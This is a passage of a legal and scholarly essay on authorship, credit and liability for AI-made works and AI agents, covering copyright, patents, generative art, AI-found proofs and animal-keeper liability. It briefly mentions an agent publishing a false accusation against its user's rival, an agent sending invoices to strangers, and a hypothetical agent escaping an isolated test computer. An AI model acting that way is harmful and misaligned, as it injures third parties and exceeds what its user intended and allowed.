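Arranging also involves far more options than picking a favourite. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose ten pictures from a hundred and put them in order. But having many options does not make an arrangement creative. Sorting the pictures by file name takes no creativity, and neither did listing subscribers alphabetically in the *Feist* telephone directory.

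The resulting right is narrow. Kashtanova has grounds to object if someone reproduces the book's pages, but not if someone prints one unedited Midjourney image on a mug.

A right in selection and arrangement works fairly well even when a process produces a million outputs, because generating more pictures adds nothing to a person's rights until she does something creative with them, and she can arrange only so many. That limit disappears if an agent also does the arranging. Suppose the printmaker's agent generates 10,000 images, picks twelve and lays them out as a calendar. The agent has done much of what Kashtanova did, but no person has, so on the Office's reasoning the calendar's arrangement has no author. If the printmaker picks and orders the pictures herself, she may be the author of the selection and arrangement.

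Editing tools make it harder to distinguish a picture from an arrangement. The U.S. Copyright Office describes a Midjourney feature that lets users mark part of an image and regenerate only that part. In Midjourney's demonstration, a trail through a meadow becomes a stream. A user who edits a whole picture this way chooses where to make changes and which version of each part to keep, but the program still draws every part.

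### Proof of choices in Chinese courts

China has no special rule for works without a human author, so its courts have had to decide whether users made enough choices to be authors themselves. In *Li v. Liu*, the 2023 case about the Stable Diffusion image, the court found that the user had, and he won against a defendant who had shared the image online. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes another case, in which the plaintiff had generated an image and then edited it with ordinary software. Two businesses used the image and an adaptation of it without permission, and both had to pay compensation. This second ruling partly matches American practice, since the US Copyright Office also recognises creative edits, though it would protect only the edits.

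The legal scholar Mira Moldawer describes "shifting grounds" in Chinese law on AI and originality. Later rulings were stricter about evidence. In 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a claim to Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because the claimant had no adequate record of the creative choices behind them. That year the Beijing Internet Court, which had decided *Li v. Liu*, also rejected a claim by a user who could not prove creative input.

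Such records are worth requesting because a finished picture doesn't show whether its user shaped it over fifty rounds or accepted the first attempt. Prompts, rejected versions and edits can help show which happened. Allen would have done badly by this standard, since he refused to disclose his prompts.

Requiring proof favors people who can document their choices. This disadvantages an honest user who deletes her drafts, but it also makes mass claims difficult, since nobody can show a million separate sets of creative choices. An agent might log every step it took in making a million pictures, but the log would mostly be evidence of the agent's choices, not the user's.

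### Making the arrangements

Under British law, a work can have an author even when no person made any creative choices. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author, and the copyright lasts 50 years. Lord Young, the minister responsible, called it the first copyright legislation anywhere to deal specifically with AI, and he wanted people to be able to invest in AI systems with confidence. According to the UK government, Parliament also had more mundane products in mind, such as weather maps and statistical data.

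For an AI agent, several people could fit the description. Suppose a company builds a marketing agent on a model that another firm, the developer, trained. The company, as deployer, writes the agent's standing instructions, gives it tools and rents it to artists. An artist then gives it her prints, some money and the goal of selling more. Grimmelmann (2016, *There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work*) thinks it is unnecessary, though tempting, to call the program the author when one person runs an unpredictably complicated program that another wrote. Ginsburg and Budiardjo accept that sometimes neither the designer nor the user contributes enough, which leaves the work "authorless". Section 9(3) aims to avoid that outcome.

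The UK government says that when a general-purpose AI responds to a prompt, the author will usually be the person who entered it. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), the best-known English decision on the section, the High Court held that the author of the images on the screen of a pool video game was the man who had designed and programmed it, not the player, who had merely played the game.

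These positions are compatible if the author is whoever arranged for the particular work. The game's programmer had devised the table, the balls and the rules that combined them, so he had prepared for every image a player could produce. The developer of a general-purpose model has made posters possible without preparing for any particular one. The artist is therefore usually the best candidate for author in the example of the rented agent. The company would have a stronger claim if it had standing instructions for every agent to design a poster in its first week from the company's own template.

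The printmaker set up her agent herself and supplied its goal, money and accounts, so she would probably count as the author of the poster under section 9(3), though she has no such claim in the United States. Her position would hardly change if she gave the agent only a standing purpose, because the section covers people who configure a process even if nobody directs it. Her claim would be weaker if the agent spent months choosing its own projects, since a court might doubt that she had arranged for a work she never had in mind.

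Section 9(3) rewards organisation and investment, much as the law rewards a record producer. In Britain, recordings of birdsong and recordings generated by AI systems get similar protection to recordings of music, with no test of creativity. But section 9(3) covers only original works, and the courts now define an original work as its author's own intellectual creation, showing a "personal touch". It is hard to see how a work with no human author could meet that test. The UK government admits that the section's scope is unclear, but doubts that a court would conclude it can never apply, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect.

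The original case for the section is weaker now that works are cheap to generate. In the 1980s, producing a useful work with a computer could be difficult and expensive, and a legal right might encourage people to try. Today someone could arrange for a million pictures in an afternoon and claim 50 years of protection for each. Many respondents to the government's consultation feared that such works would flood the market, and 78 per cent of online respondents opposed keeping the protection. This figure partly reflects the large number of responses from the creative industries, but the AI sector also showed little enthusiasm for the section. OpenAI said that removing it would not affect the company. Some respondents suggested a shorter right, generally of two to ten years, which would suit the small effort involved.

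In March 2026, the government proposed removing the protection unless evidence of its value emerges, while keeping copyright for works that people make with AI's help. The law firm RPC, in *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, describes repeal as the government's preferred option. The government has not yet changed the law, and another firm, Mishcon de Reya, noted in July that existing copyright law still applies.

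### The cow and the calf

Stephen Thaler, whose American copyright claim failed, relied on the rule that a farmer who owns a cow also owns her calf to claim patents in Britain. He said that his AI system DABUS had devised new products by itself. He called these inventions its fruits and said he was entitled to patent them because he owned DABUS. He also said that he had been the first to possess them, and that they were unsurprising because DABUS was designed to invent.

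The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Thaler v. Comptroller-General* (2023). Under the Patents Act 1977, only an inventor or someone whose right derives from the inventor, such as an employer, can obtain a patent. The Court held that an inventor must be a human being, so there was no inventor from whom Thaler could derive a right. It also held that the rule about the calf, which lawyers call accession, concerns tangible property produced by other tangible property. DABUS had produced concepts, and the Court saw "no principled basis" for extending the rule to them.

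Only one farmer can keep a particular calf, so someone has to have it, and the cow's owner is a natural choice. But any number of people can use the same invention at once, so leaving it unowned deprives nobody of its use, whereas a patent lets one person exclude everyone else. For the same reason, if the printmaker's agent orders 500 printed posters with her money, she owns the sheets of paper, but owning them doesn't give her a right to stop anyone from copying the design.

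Ownership would be a poor basis for authorship even if the law allowed it. It rewards capital, so whoever owned the most machines would own the most works. It also would not help most people who use AI agents. The printmaker probably rents access to a model that belongs to its developer and runs on a data centre's computers, so the rule about the calf would favour the developer or the data centre company unless a contract said otherwise.

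Thaler lost partly because of how he described the facts. The Court emphasised that he had never claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a "highly sophisticated tool", and said that the outcome "might well have been different" if he had. The patent office and the courts took his account as given, so no one investigated whether DABUS had invented anything by itself.

### Conceiving an invention

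American patent law requires more of an inventor than choosing a result or arranging for its creation. An inventor must have conceived the invention, which means forming in her mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experiment. *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), from the US Patent and Trademark Office, applies this test to people who use AI. Quoting a 1994 appeals court decision, it says an inventor needs a particular solution to the problem, "not just a general goal or research plan".

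The guidance replaced a February 2024 version, which had applied the rules for joint inventors to people working with AI. Those rules require, among other things, each person to have made a significant contribution. The USPTO now says that they apply only between people, since an AI system cannot be a joint inventor. A person working alone with AI must meet the ordinary test of conception. The guidance compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. It treats them as tools of the person who conceived the invention, even if they "generate ideas".

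Suppose the printmaker asks her agent to find an ink that does not fade in sunlight, and after a month of simulations it gives her a complete formula. Her request was only a goal, so she had not conceived the ink when the agent started. Once she reads and understands the formula, she has a definite idea of the ink, but she learned it rather than worked it out. If learning it were enough, she could become an inventor by adopting the agent's result. The guidance does not discuss such a case directly, but it requires that the idea form in the inventor's mind, which suggests that reading the answer is not enough.

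The guidance's rule for plant patents supports the same conclusion. Under that rule, someone who claims a new variety must have contributed to its creation, as well as recognised that it is unusual and reproduced it. A gardener therefore can't patent a remarkable seedling that she noticed but did nothing to produce. By analogy, the printmaker would need to have contributed something to the formula, perhaps by working out which compound would block the light and leaving the agent to test the proportions.

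In practice, the rule may be easy to evade. The USPTO generally presumes that the people named in an application are the true inventors. The printmaker could name herself, and what she had conceived might be questioned only years later, if a competitor challenged the patent in court.

Being able to generate results easily matters more in patent law than in copyright because, as Frank pointed out in the mezzotint case, a patent holder can enforce the patent even against someone who independently arrives at the same thing. Someone who patented thousands of an agent's formulas could block chemists who had never heard of her or her agent. If the law strictly required conception, she could claim only as many inventions as she had thought through. If reading the agent's results were enough, the main limits would be her reading speed, the filing fees and the patent office's other tests, such as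 whether an invention is new.

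## Credit in generative art and machine-written mathematics

Artists and mathematicians seldom go to court over who made a work. They settle credit through wall labels, concert programmes, author lists and citations, and someone who claims too much mainly risks the contempt of colleagues. These customs can be more generous than copyright because naming someone as the inventor of a method doesn't stop anybody else from using it.

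### Instructions, coins and a drawing program

In *What is Generative Art?* (2003), the artist and theorist Philip Galanter defines generative art as any practice in which an artist starts a system that runs with some autonomy and makes or contributes to the work. The system can be a computer program, a machine or a set of rules in plain language, so the definition includes much art made without computers. Galanter assumes that there is an artist, so his definition can't settle who that is when several people have a claim.

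Sol LeWitt, an American conceptual artist, began making wall drawings in 1968 and soon had other people draw most of them. For *Wall Drawing #118* (1971), he told them to place fifty points at random, spread evenly over a wall, and connect them all with straight lines in hard pencil. His instructions fixed the number of lines at 1,225, one for each pair of points, but left the position of every point open. Museums credit the drawing to LeWitt and often name the people who drew it as well.

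In a short 1971 text, LeWitt wrote that he expected each draftsman to understand the plan differently, and he called the artist and the draftsman collaborators. But he regarded the drawing as his own only if the draftsman followed the plan. A draftsman who broke it became the artist, though LeWitt thought the drawing would then be a parody. This rule works because his plans are precise enough for anyone to check a drawing against them. The rule would be hard to apply to the printmaker's agent, since almost any poster is consistent with an instruction to sell prints.

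John Cage composed his piano piece *Music of Changes* (1951) by tossing coins. He drew up charts of sounds, durations and degrees of loudness, then chose cells from them using the *I Ching*, a Chinese book of divination in which six tosses of three coins pick out one of 64 figures. He decided what went into the charts and what the coins would determine, but left the order of events to chance because he wanted to keep his own taste and memory out of the music. He wrote out the results as a score, which the pianist had to play exactly. A year later, in *4′33″*, he fixed only the lengths of three silent movements and left the sounds to whatever happened in the room. Concert programmes name Cage as the composer of both pieces.

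Harold Cohen was an established British painter when he began writing the drawing program AARON in California in the early 1970s. He worked on it until he died in 2016, and used to joke that he would be the first artist to have a posthumous exhibition of new work. He wrote rules for closing a shape or placing one figure behind another, and later for how limbs join a body and how plants branch. AARON applied these rules to whatever it had drawn so far, with some random choices, so Cohen did not know what a given picture would look like. For years he coloured the drawings by hand, but later versions chose the colours too. Museums credit the pictures to Cohen and usually mention AARON.

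LeWitt, Cage and Cohen get credit mainly for devising procedures worth running. By that standard, someone who types prompts into an image generator could also earn credit if her way of using it were interesting in itself. But Cohen spent four decades turning what he knew about drawing into rules, whereas a generator's ability to draw comes from its developers and the people whose pictures they trained it on.

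### The sale of *Edmond de Belamy*

Crediting whoever devised the procedure is difficult when several people did. In October 2018, Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a blurred portrait of a man, for $432,500, over 40 times its estimate. The image came from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one neural network makes pictures and another learns to distinguish them from real examples. Training them against each other improves both.

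In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) list the people involved. Obvious, a Paris art collective, selected, printed, marketed and sold the image, and received all the money. Ian Goodfellow had invented GANs, and three other researchers had developed the version that Obvious used, which was trained on old paintings. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist, had the most awkward claim. He had written code for producing Renaissance-style pictures and put it online, along with networks he had already trained. Obvious seems to have reused his code with minor changes. Barrat said that the group "almost immediately started producing work identical" to what his networks made.

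Barrat had made his code public, so Obvious was not necessarily wrong to use it, and the dispute is mostly about credit. If credit belongs to whoever devised the procedure, Barrat has a better claim to the look of the portrait than Obvious, because he had already trained this kind of network on old paintings and shown the results. Goodfellow's claim is weaker, since a GAN, like a camera, can make pictures of almost anything. Obvious chose this particular image and persuaded people to look at it, and the art world has rewarded that sort of contribution at least since Marcel Duchamp submitted a urinal to an exhibition in 1917.

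Christie's mentioned few of these people in its publicity. It said that the portrait "is not the product of a human mind" and that an artificial intelligence had created it.

### Describing the AI as a tool or as an agent

Epstein and colleagues studied whether that kind of language affects who gets the credit. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave them a story about an AI artwork. The story had four human roles: an artist who trained the algorithm, a curator who picked the picture and took it to auction, a technologist who created the learning algorithm, and a "crowd" whose work supplied the training data. It ended with either a prestigious sale or a fine for violating copyright.

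In their first study, participants who rated the AI above the median for human-likeness gave it an average responsibility score of 4.75, while the others gave it 3.03. This is only a correlation, so in a second study the researchers varied how they described the AI. Some participants read about a human artist who used the AI as a tool, and others read about an AI artist that acted for itself. The reported test statistics suggest that at least 320 people took part.

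Participants who read about an AI artist assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who built it, and less to the human artist who used it. They also divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the four human roles, and again the artist's share fell and the technologist's rose. If the two groups were about equal in size, the artist's responsibility fell by roughly 0.4 standard deviations and the artist's share of the money by 0.6, which are moderate effects. Across both versions, participants still held the artist most accountable, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

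The two stories differed in what the AI did and in how human it sounded, so the study can't show which difference mattered, as the researchers acknowledge. They also suggest that their participants would give Barrat some credit, but they didn't ask participants about him. He doesn't fit neatly into one role, because he wrote code, like the technologist, and trained networks, like the artist.

No direct replication appears to have followed. *Boundary crossing*, a 2023 experiment, also varied how human-like an AI painter seemed, but it tested whether this led people to rate its painting higher and accept it as a painter. The original study is worth repeating now that so many people have used an image generator.

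### Proofs that no person found

Mathematicians had to address similar questions quickly in 2026. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers without Lean code.

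That month OpenAI also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Lausson (2026), in *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »*, reported that the material ran to 1,147 pages. OpenAI gave it to five outside experts. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese article on the announcement, describes the job of such teams as understanding and verifying a proof, explaining it to others, and checking which earlier work it draws on.

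The experts' statement of 25 November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains why a computer could not do all of the checking. Lean can determine whether a proof is valid, but someone still has to decide whether it proves the theorem that OpenAI announced. At first, the formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that the earlier work behind the construction was "not properly credited".

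A dispute about credit had already broken out in September, when OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof solves one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, reports that 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. The paper's title page lists one author, "OPENAI". The company has said it will not claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

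In *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an anonymous Belgian researcher objects that a company's name hides who contributed what. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing a method for showing that solutions of fluid equations can break down under an external force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had extended that method with much help from AI models. OpenAI says its agents began work after it heard a rumour that someone might have solved a Millennium problem, and that neither its staff nor its agents had access to the pair's unpublished work. It admits it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. The researcher concludes that the public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI benefited from their ideas.

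The mathematician Olga Holtz, whom Torres quotes, points out that checking a proof in Lean "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit". Author names don't settle it either. One proof has a company's name on it, while News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) attributes another famous AI-assisted proof to Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. Readers can learn very little from these names about how much the humans did in each case.

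On 11 September, Tao (2026) announced a joint declaration on mathematics and AI by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they complain, among other things, that hurried announcements leave no time to cite related work, which causes serious problems of attribution and plagiarism. When a language model leaves out a citation, somebody else has to answer for it, because the model has no standing among colleagues to lose, as a mathematician does.

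### Explaining the work and answering for it

Theoretical computer scientists have turned this thought into a rule for STOC 2027, one of their leading conferences. The programme committee explains in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools now make it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. It worries about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers. The worry has some basis, since a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science told 정 (2026, *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*) that people without mathematical training are producing more and more papers whose content they don't understand.

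STOC lets authors use AI freely if they disclose it, but all authors must be human, and STOC holds them fully responsible for what they submit. They may each submit at most five papers, under their own names, partly because the committee thinks they should be willing to stand behind their work. At least one author of every paper must also appear in a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the problem, the key ideas of the proof and the main difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper just because the talk is poor. Despite these requirements, the public list of submissions has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

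The video rule suggests the principle that an author is someone who can explain the work and will answer for it. Explaining a proof means being able to tell a colleague why a step is there and what would go wrong without it. Answering for it means correcting its errors and accepting criticism if it turns out to be wrong or to borrow without credit. On this principle, an AI system can't be an author however good its proofs are, because although it may explain them very well, it can't stake a reputation on them. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same idea at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Authors there may now use AI to create content, but they remain fully responsible and can't list the AI as an author.

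The principle gives doubtful results for people who understand a proof they did not find. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes on his blog that Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof closely with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. He thinks she probably now understands the proof as well as anyone does, and she has given two well-received talks on it. Aaronson still describes the proof as the crown jewel of OpenAI's release, and it would be odd to call Moshkovitz its author, just as a good student is not an author of the textbook.

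Credit doesn't strictly require the ability to explain the work either. Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with formulas that he often could not justify to other mathematicians, and nobody doubts that they were his. LeWitt and Cohen are dead and can't take responsibility for anything, but we still credit new LeWitt wall drawings to LeWitt.

Moshkovitz is not the proof's author because she played no part in making it. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, argues that a person's reasons must shape how a work develops. The person must be able to change her mind along the way and redirect the process, so supplying the first idea or picking the final version is not enough. Cao considers this condition important for authorship but not sufficient. Taken strictly, it seems too demanding in Cage's case, since he did his reasoning beforehand and deliberately did not overrule the coins. A better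 condition would require that a person's reasons shape the work before or while the process runs.

The most plausible principle is therefore that an author must both help make the work and answer for it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors already requires every author to have contributed substantially to the work and to accept accountability for it. Someone who understands a proof but did not find it can meet only the second requirement. She can vouch for the proof, which is valuable when it is 1,147 pages long, and the paper should name her as the person vouching for it.

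If she finds a shorter route through the argument or a new way of seeing it, she is the author of that contribution. The Fields medallists hold that ideas from an AI don't really come alive until mathematicians develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject. Mathematicians have usually given less credit for explaining a result than for discovering it, and they may want to reconsider that if machines make more of the discoveries.

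The Belgian essay relays Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI offered him roughly this role, proposing that he write up the model's Navier–Stokes proof alone and acknowledge where it came from. He says the company wanted to leave out Alpöge because Alpöge worked for a competitor. The OpenAI researcher he names has publicly called the accusations false and inflammatory. A paper in which one person explains a proof and credits a model with finding it would not be dishonest. But an author's employer doesn't affect whether he can explain a proof or answer for it.

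### Full blame and partial credit

Researchers who publish a paper at the STOC conference take full responsibility for it even if AI did most of the work, but few of their colleagues would give them full credit for such a paper. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues defend this imbalance in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023). They argue that credit for a good result depends on the skill and effort a person put into it, and someone who gets a fine essay from a one-line prompt has put in very little. Blame has a lower threshold because carelessness takes no skill. If the same person publishes a false claim that she could easily have checked, she is at fault for not checking.

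This pattern is older than AI. A newspaper editor gets little of the praise for a columnist's brilliant article, but she can't excuse printing a libel by saying the columnist wrote it.

Some of the same researchers tested public opinion in *Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content* (2024), an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants judged someone who had produced a beneficial or harmful text without AI, with an ordinary language model, or with a model further trained on that person's earlier writing. They generally gave more credit to users of the personalised model than to users of the ordinary one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception among Chinese participants. This supports the argument fairly well, since credit increased when the text drew more on the person's past work, while blame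 mostly did not change.

The results of Epstein and colleagues fit this asymmetry less well. Participants held the human artist less responsible when the researchers described the AI as an agent, and the researchers found no sign that the size of this reduction depended on whether the story ended in a sale or a fine. If users always kept the full blame, the reduction should have appeared only when the story ended in a sale. One study's failure to detect a difference is weak evidence that none exists. But the asymmetry may shrink as people come to see AI systems as agents, because someone who asks a chatbot for an essay is plainly using a tool, whereas the AI artist in the story acted for itself.

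A second difficulty is that full blame seems fair only if the user could have checked the result. Nobody can check a 1,147-page proof in an afternoon, but a mathematician can wait to publish it until someone has checked it. The printmaker had no chance to check her agent's false accusation, because the agent published it while she was away. If she is to blame, it must be for how she set the agent up or for leaving it unattended.

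The printmaker's share of the credit also depends on how she set up her agent. Cohen never chose the individual lines in AARON's drawings, but he gets nearly all the credit for them because he put so much work into the program. The printmaker wrote only a short instruction, so if her agent's poster wins a design prize, she deserves little of the credit for the design.

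## Answering as a keeper: animals and dangerous things

If the printmaker's guard dog bit her rival, a court could make her pay damages without asking how far she had shaped its behaviour. Many legal systems hold an animal's keeper liable for at least some of the harm it does, even if she took every care and could not have directed the animal at the time. These rules are the oldest in law for things that act on their own, and several scholars want to extend them to AI agents.

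### Paying for the animal or giving it up

Under the Twelve Tables, a Roman code traditionally dated to about 450 BC, the owner of a four-footed animal that had done damage had to either pay for the damage or hand the animal over to the victim. Lawyers call the second option noxal surrender. Roman law also applied it to wrongs committed by slaves and by children under their father's authority.

The jurist Ulpian explained that an animal can't commit a legal wrong because it lacks reason, so the owner's duty did not depend on anyone's fault. The duty passed with the animal, so someone who bought an ox before the victim sued had to answer for what it had already done. If the ox died before the suit, the claim lapsed. The jurists also held the owner liable only if the animal had acted against the nature of its kind. If a horse kicked because someone had hurt it, its owner was not liable, though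 the person who had hurt it might be.

Noxal surrender capped the owner's loss at the value of the animal. For an AI agent that cap would be close to zero, because the printmaker could give her rival the agent's files and immediately start an identical agent. Under a modern version, the owner would have to surrender money instead. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes something similar. A person would run her agents through a company with limited liability, called an "A-corp", and a victim could claim against the company's assets. But if the printmaker's company held only her $2,000 and the agent had already spent it on advertising, the rival would get nothing. The paper accepts that experience may show a need for more liability, even unlimited liability.

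### Wild beasts, livestock and known biters

English judges held the owners of only some animals strictly liable, which means that the owners had to pay in full for the harm even if they were not at fault. Owners of wild animals, such as lions, were strictly liable. An 1857 Missouri case, quoted in vLex's *Section 12.54 Strict Liability* (2016), took from the English judge Matthew Hale the rule that an owner keeps such animals in "at his peril". Owners of straying livestock were also strictly liable for damage to a neighbour's land. The owner of a dog or another domestic animal was strictly liable only if he knew that it had a dangerous tendency. An owner who had seen his dog lunge at visitors knew enough to be liable for its first bite, although people sometimes say that the rule gives every dog one free bite.

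The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an unofficial summary of American law that courts often follow, keeps this division. *Strict Liability*, a Lewis & Clark Law School course handout, reproduces the text. Section 21 makes owners and possessors of livestock and other animals, except dogs and cats, strictly liable for physical harm when the animals intrude on someone's land. Section 22 does the same for wild animals wherever they are. Section 23 covers any other animal that the owner "knows or has reason to know" has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, if the harm results from that tendency. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, quotes an example from the previous edition that shows why the link between the harm and the animal's dangerousness matters. A keeper is liable if his tame bear mauls someone, but if the bear escapes, falls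 asleep on a dark road and a careful driver runs into it, the keeper is liable only if he was negligent.

England replaced its common-law rules with the *Animals Act 1971*. Under section 2(1), a keeper is strictly liable for any damage done by an animal of a dangerous species. This means a species that people do not commonly domesticate in the British Islands and whose adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained. It makes no difference whether the keeper knew about the danger. For all other animals, section 2(2) sets three conditions:

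1. The animal was likely to cause this kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
2. That likelihood was due to characteristics that the species does not normally have, or does not normally have "except at particular times or in particular circumstances".
3. The keeper knew about those characteristics.

A separate section covers straying livestock. Another protects the keeper from claims by people who voluntarily accepted the risk. In *Bodey v Hall* (2011), a High Court case, a startled horse tipped a groom out of a pony trap. The judge found that she was an experienced horsewoman who had fully understood that this could happen.

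### The Henleys' runaway horses

Shortly after midnight on 29 August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home from the hotel he managed in Devon when a horse ran into his car and seriously injured him. The horse belonged to Dr and Mrs Henley, who kept it in a field with two ponies. Something that was never identified had terrified the three animals, and they had broken through the fence and fled for about a mile to the main road.

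The trial judge found that the fence was adequate, so the negligence claim failed. He then applied section 2(2). A loose horse may be unlikely to hurt anyone, but any injury it causes is likely to be severe, which satisfied the first condition. Horses do not normally charge through obstacles, but they do when they panic, which satisfied the second. Mrs Henley agreed that she knew this about horses, which satisfied the third. The judge still rejected the claim because he thought the panic was not closely enough connected with the collision. He relied on an earlier case in which a malicious intruder had let horses out. The court in that case had decided that the real cause of the accident was the horses' release onto the road, not their galloping.

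In the Court of Appeal's decision in *Mirvahedy v Henley & Anor* (2001), Lady Justice Hale disagreed about causation because panic had driven the Henleys' horses out of the field and they were still behaving abnormally when they crashed into the traffic. She also concluded that the keepers did not need to know that their horses had been frightened that night. In her view, the Act requires knowledge only of the characteristic, so it was enough to know that frightened horses bolt.

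The Henleys appealed to the House of Lords, then the highest court in the country. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), the Lords had to decide whether a keeper is strictly liable when an animal does only what any animal of its species would do in the circumstances. Earlier judges had disagreed. Some had held that the second condition covers an untrained guard dog that attacks an intruder at night, as any such dog might. Others saw no sense in imposing strict liability for normal behaviour. Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* reports that the Lords decided for Mirvahedy by three votes to two.

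Lord Nicholls accepted that on this reading most dangerous behaviour would satisfy the second condition. A cow that stumbles and falls on someone would not, because the danger comes from her weight, which cows have at all times. He also saw policy arguments on both sides. People who keep animals know the risks and perhaps should bear them, but the ordinary risks of common animals may also be ones that people should accept as part of everyday life. He thought Parliament had to choose between these arguments.

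A court following the *Restatement* would probably have decided the case differently. Bolting in fright is not abnormal for horses, so section 23 would not apply, and Simons explains that the rule on straying livestock does not cover animals that wander onto a highway. Mirvahedy would therefore have had to prove negligence, which he had failed to do.

Even under strict liability, a victim must prove what happened. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025) describes a claim by someone who had fallen from a horse. The claim failed because the judge could find only that the horse had seen or heard something, or thought it had. Someone harmed by an AI agent might have similar trouble if nobody had kept a log of what it did.

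### Reservoirs and other dangerous things

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords applied similar reasoning to a reservoir. Rylands, a mill owner, had hired contractors to build it above some old mine shafts, which they found but did not seal properly. When the reservoir filled, the water burst through and flooded Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had to pay for the damage, although he had not been careless himself. Mr Justice Blackburn, whose reasoning the Lords approved, compared the water to straying cattle. He held that anyone who brings onto his land, for his own purposes, something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in at his peril.

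The Lords added that the use of the land must be "non-natural". Later English courts narrowed the rule further. They required the kind of harm to be foreseeable and the use of the land to be extraordinary, and they excluded claims for personal injury. American courts developed a broader rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under section 20 of the *Restatement*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and carries a "highly significant" risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

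The idea of escape fits AI agents less well than it fits water. The Qwen agent that sent invoices to strangers used the email and payments account Bottleneck Labs had given it, so it did not break out of anything. An agent that broke out of an isolated test computer would be more like water escaping from the reservoir.

### Why the keeper pays

The Law Commission, whose 1967 report led to the Animals Act, thought it reasonable that the keeper of a dangerous animal should bear the special risk of keeping it. It added that the keeper can insure against that risk more conveniently than a potential victim can. Earlier English and Scottish committees had instead recommended abolishing the special rules and relying on negligence, and a commission in New South Wales did the same a few years later.

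Simons identifies six reasons in the *Restatement* for this kind of strict liability. Two concern incentives. It can encourage care where carelessness would be hard to prove, and it makes people consider whether to carry on an activity at all. A court can easily decide whether a tiger's cage was strong enough, but will struggle to decide whether someone should have owned a tiger. The other four reasons concern fairness. For example, a tiger's owner imposes a risk on her neighbours that they do not impose on her, and she keeps most of the benefit.

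Unequal risks and benefits also explain why the law is usually more lenient with owners of ordinary dogs. Many people own dogs, so the risks are largely mutual. Simons doubts that the distinction is so clear, since a pet tiger might also be a companion to its owner, and a neighbour without a dog gains little from the one next door. By his account, half of American jurisdictions had statutes imposing strict liability for dog bites even when the owner had no warning.

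The *Restatement* also suggests that strict liability is fairer when one party is almost the only cause of the harm. Simons rejects this argument because most accidents involve the activities of both parties. An AI agent's mistakes usually have many causes, so the argument would be of little help there anyway.

None of these reasons depends on anyone having directed the animal, so a keeper's liability is very different from authorship. The printmaker would be as much a keeper whether she gave her agent a standing purpose or approved every step.

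### Who keeps an AI agent?

English law does not treat anyone as the keeper of an AI agent. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that a legal taskforce has concluded that existing concepts such as contract, negligence and product liability can largely deal with the harm AI causes. Legislators or courts would have to extend the keeper rules to AI agents.

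*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes a new law modelled on the Animals Act, with the user as keeper. But the Act defines a keeper mainly as the person who owns the animal or has it in his possession, as Smith explains in *Liability under the Animals Act 1971*. As with the cow and the calf, ownership points to the developer rather than to a printmaker who rents access to the model. Possession may point to the company that hosts the model.

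The reasons behind the Act apply to her, at least in part. She decided that an agent should approach strangers on her behalf, gave it an email account and would have kept the profits. She could have required it to ask before publishing anything. But the developer gave the model its tendencies through training, earns money from every user, and can correct a fault in all the copies it controls at the same time. It can probably also insure more cheaply, since it has data on far more agents than she does. The host can shut the agent down but may know nothing about its task.

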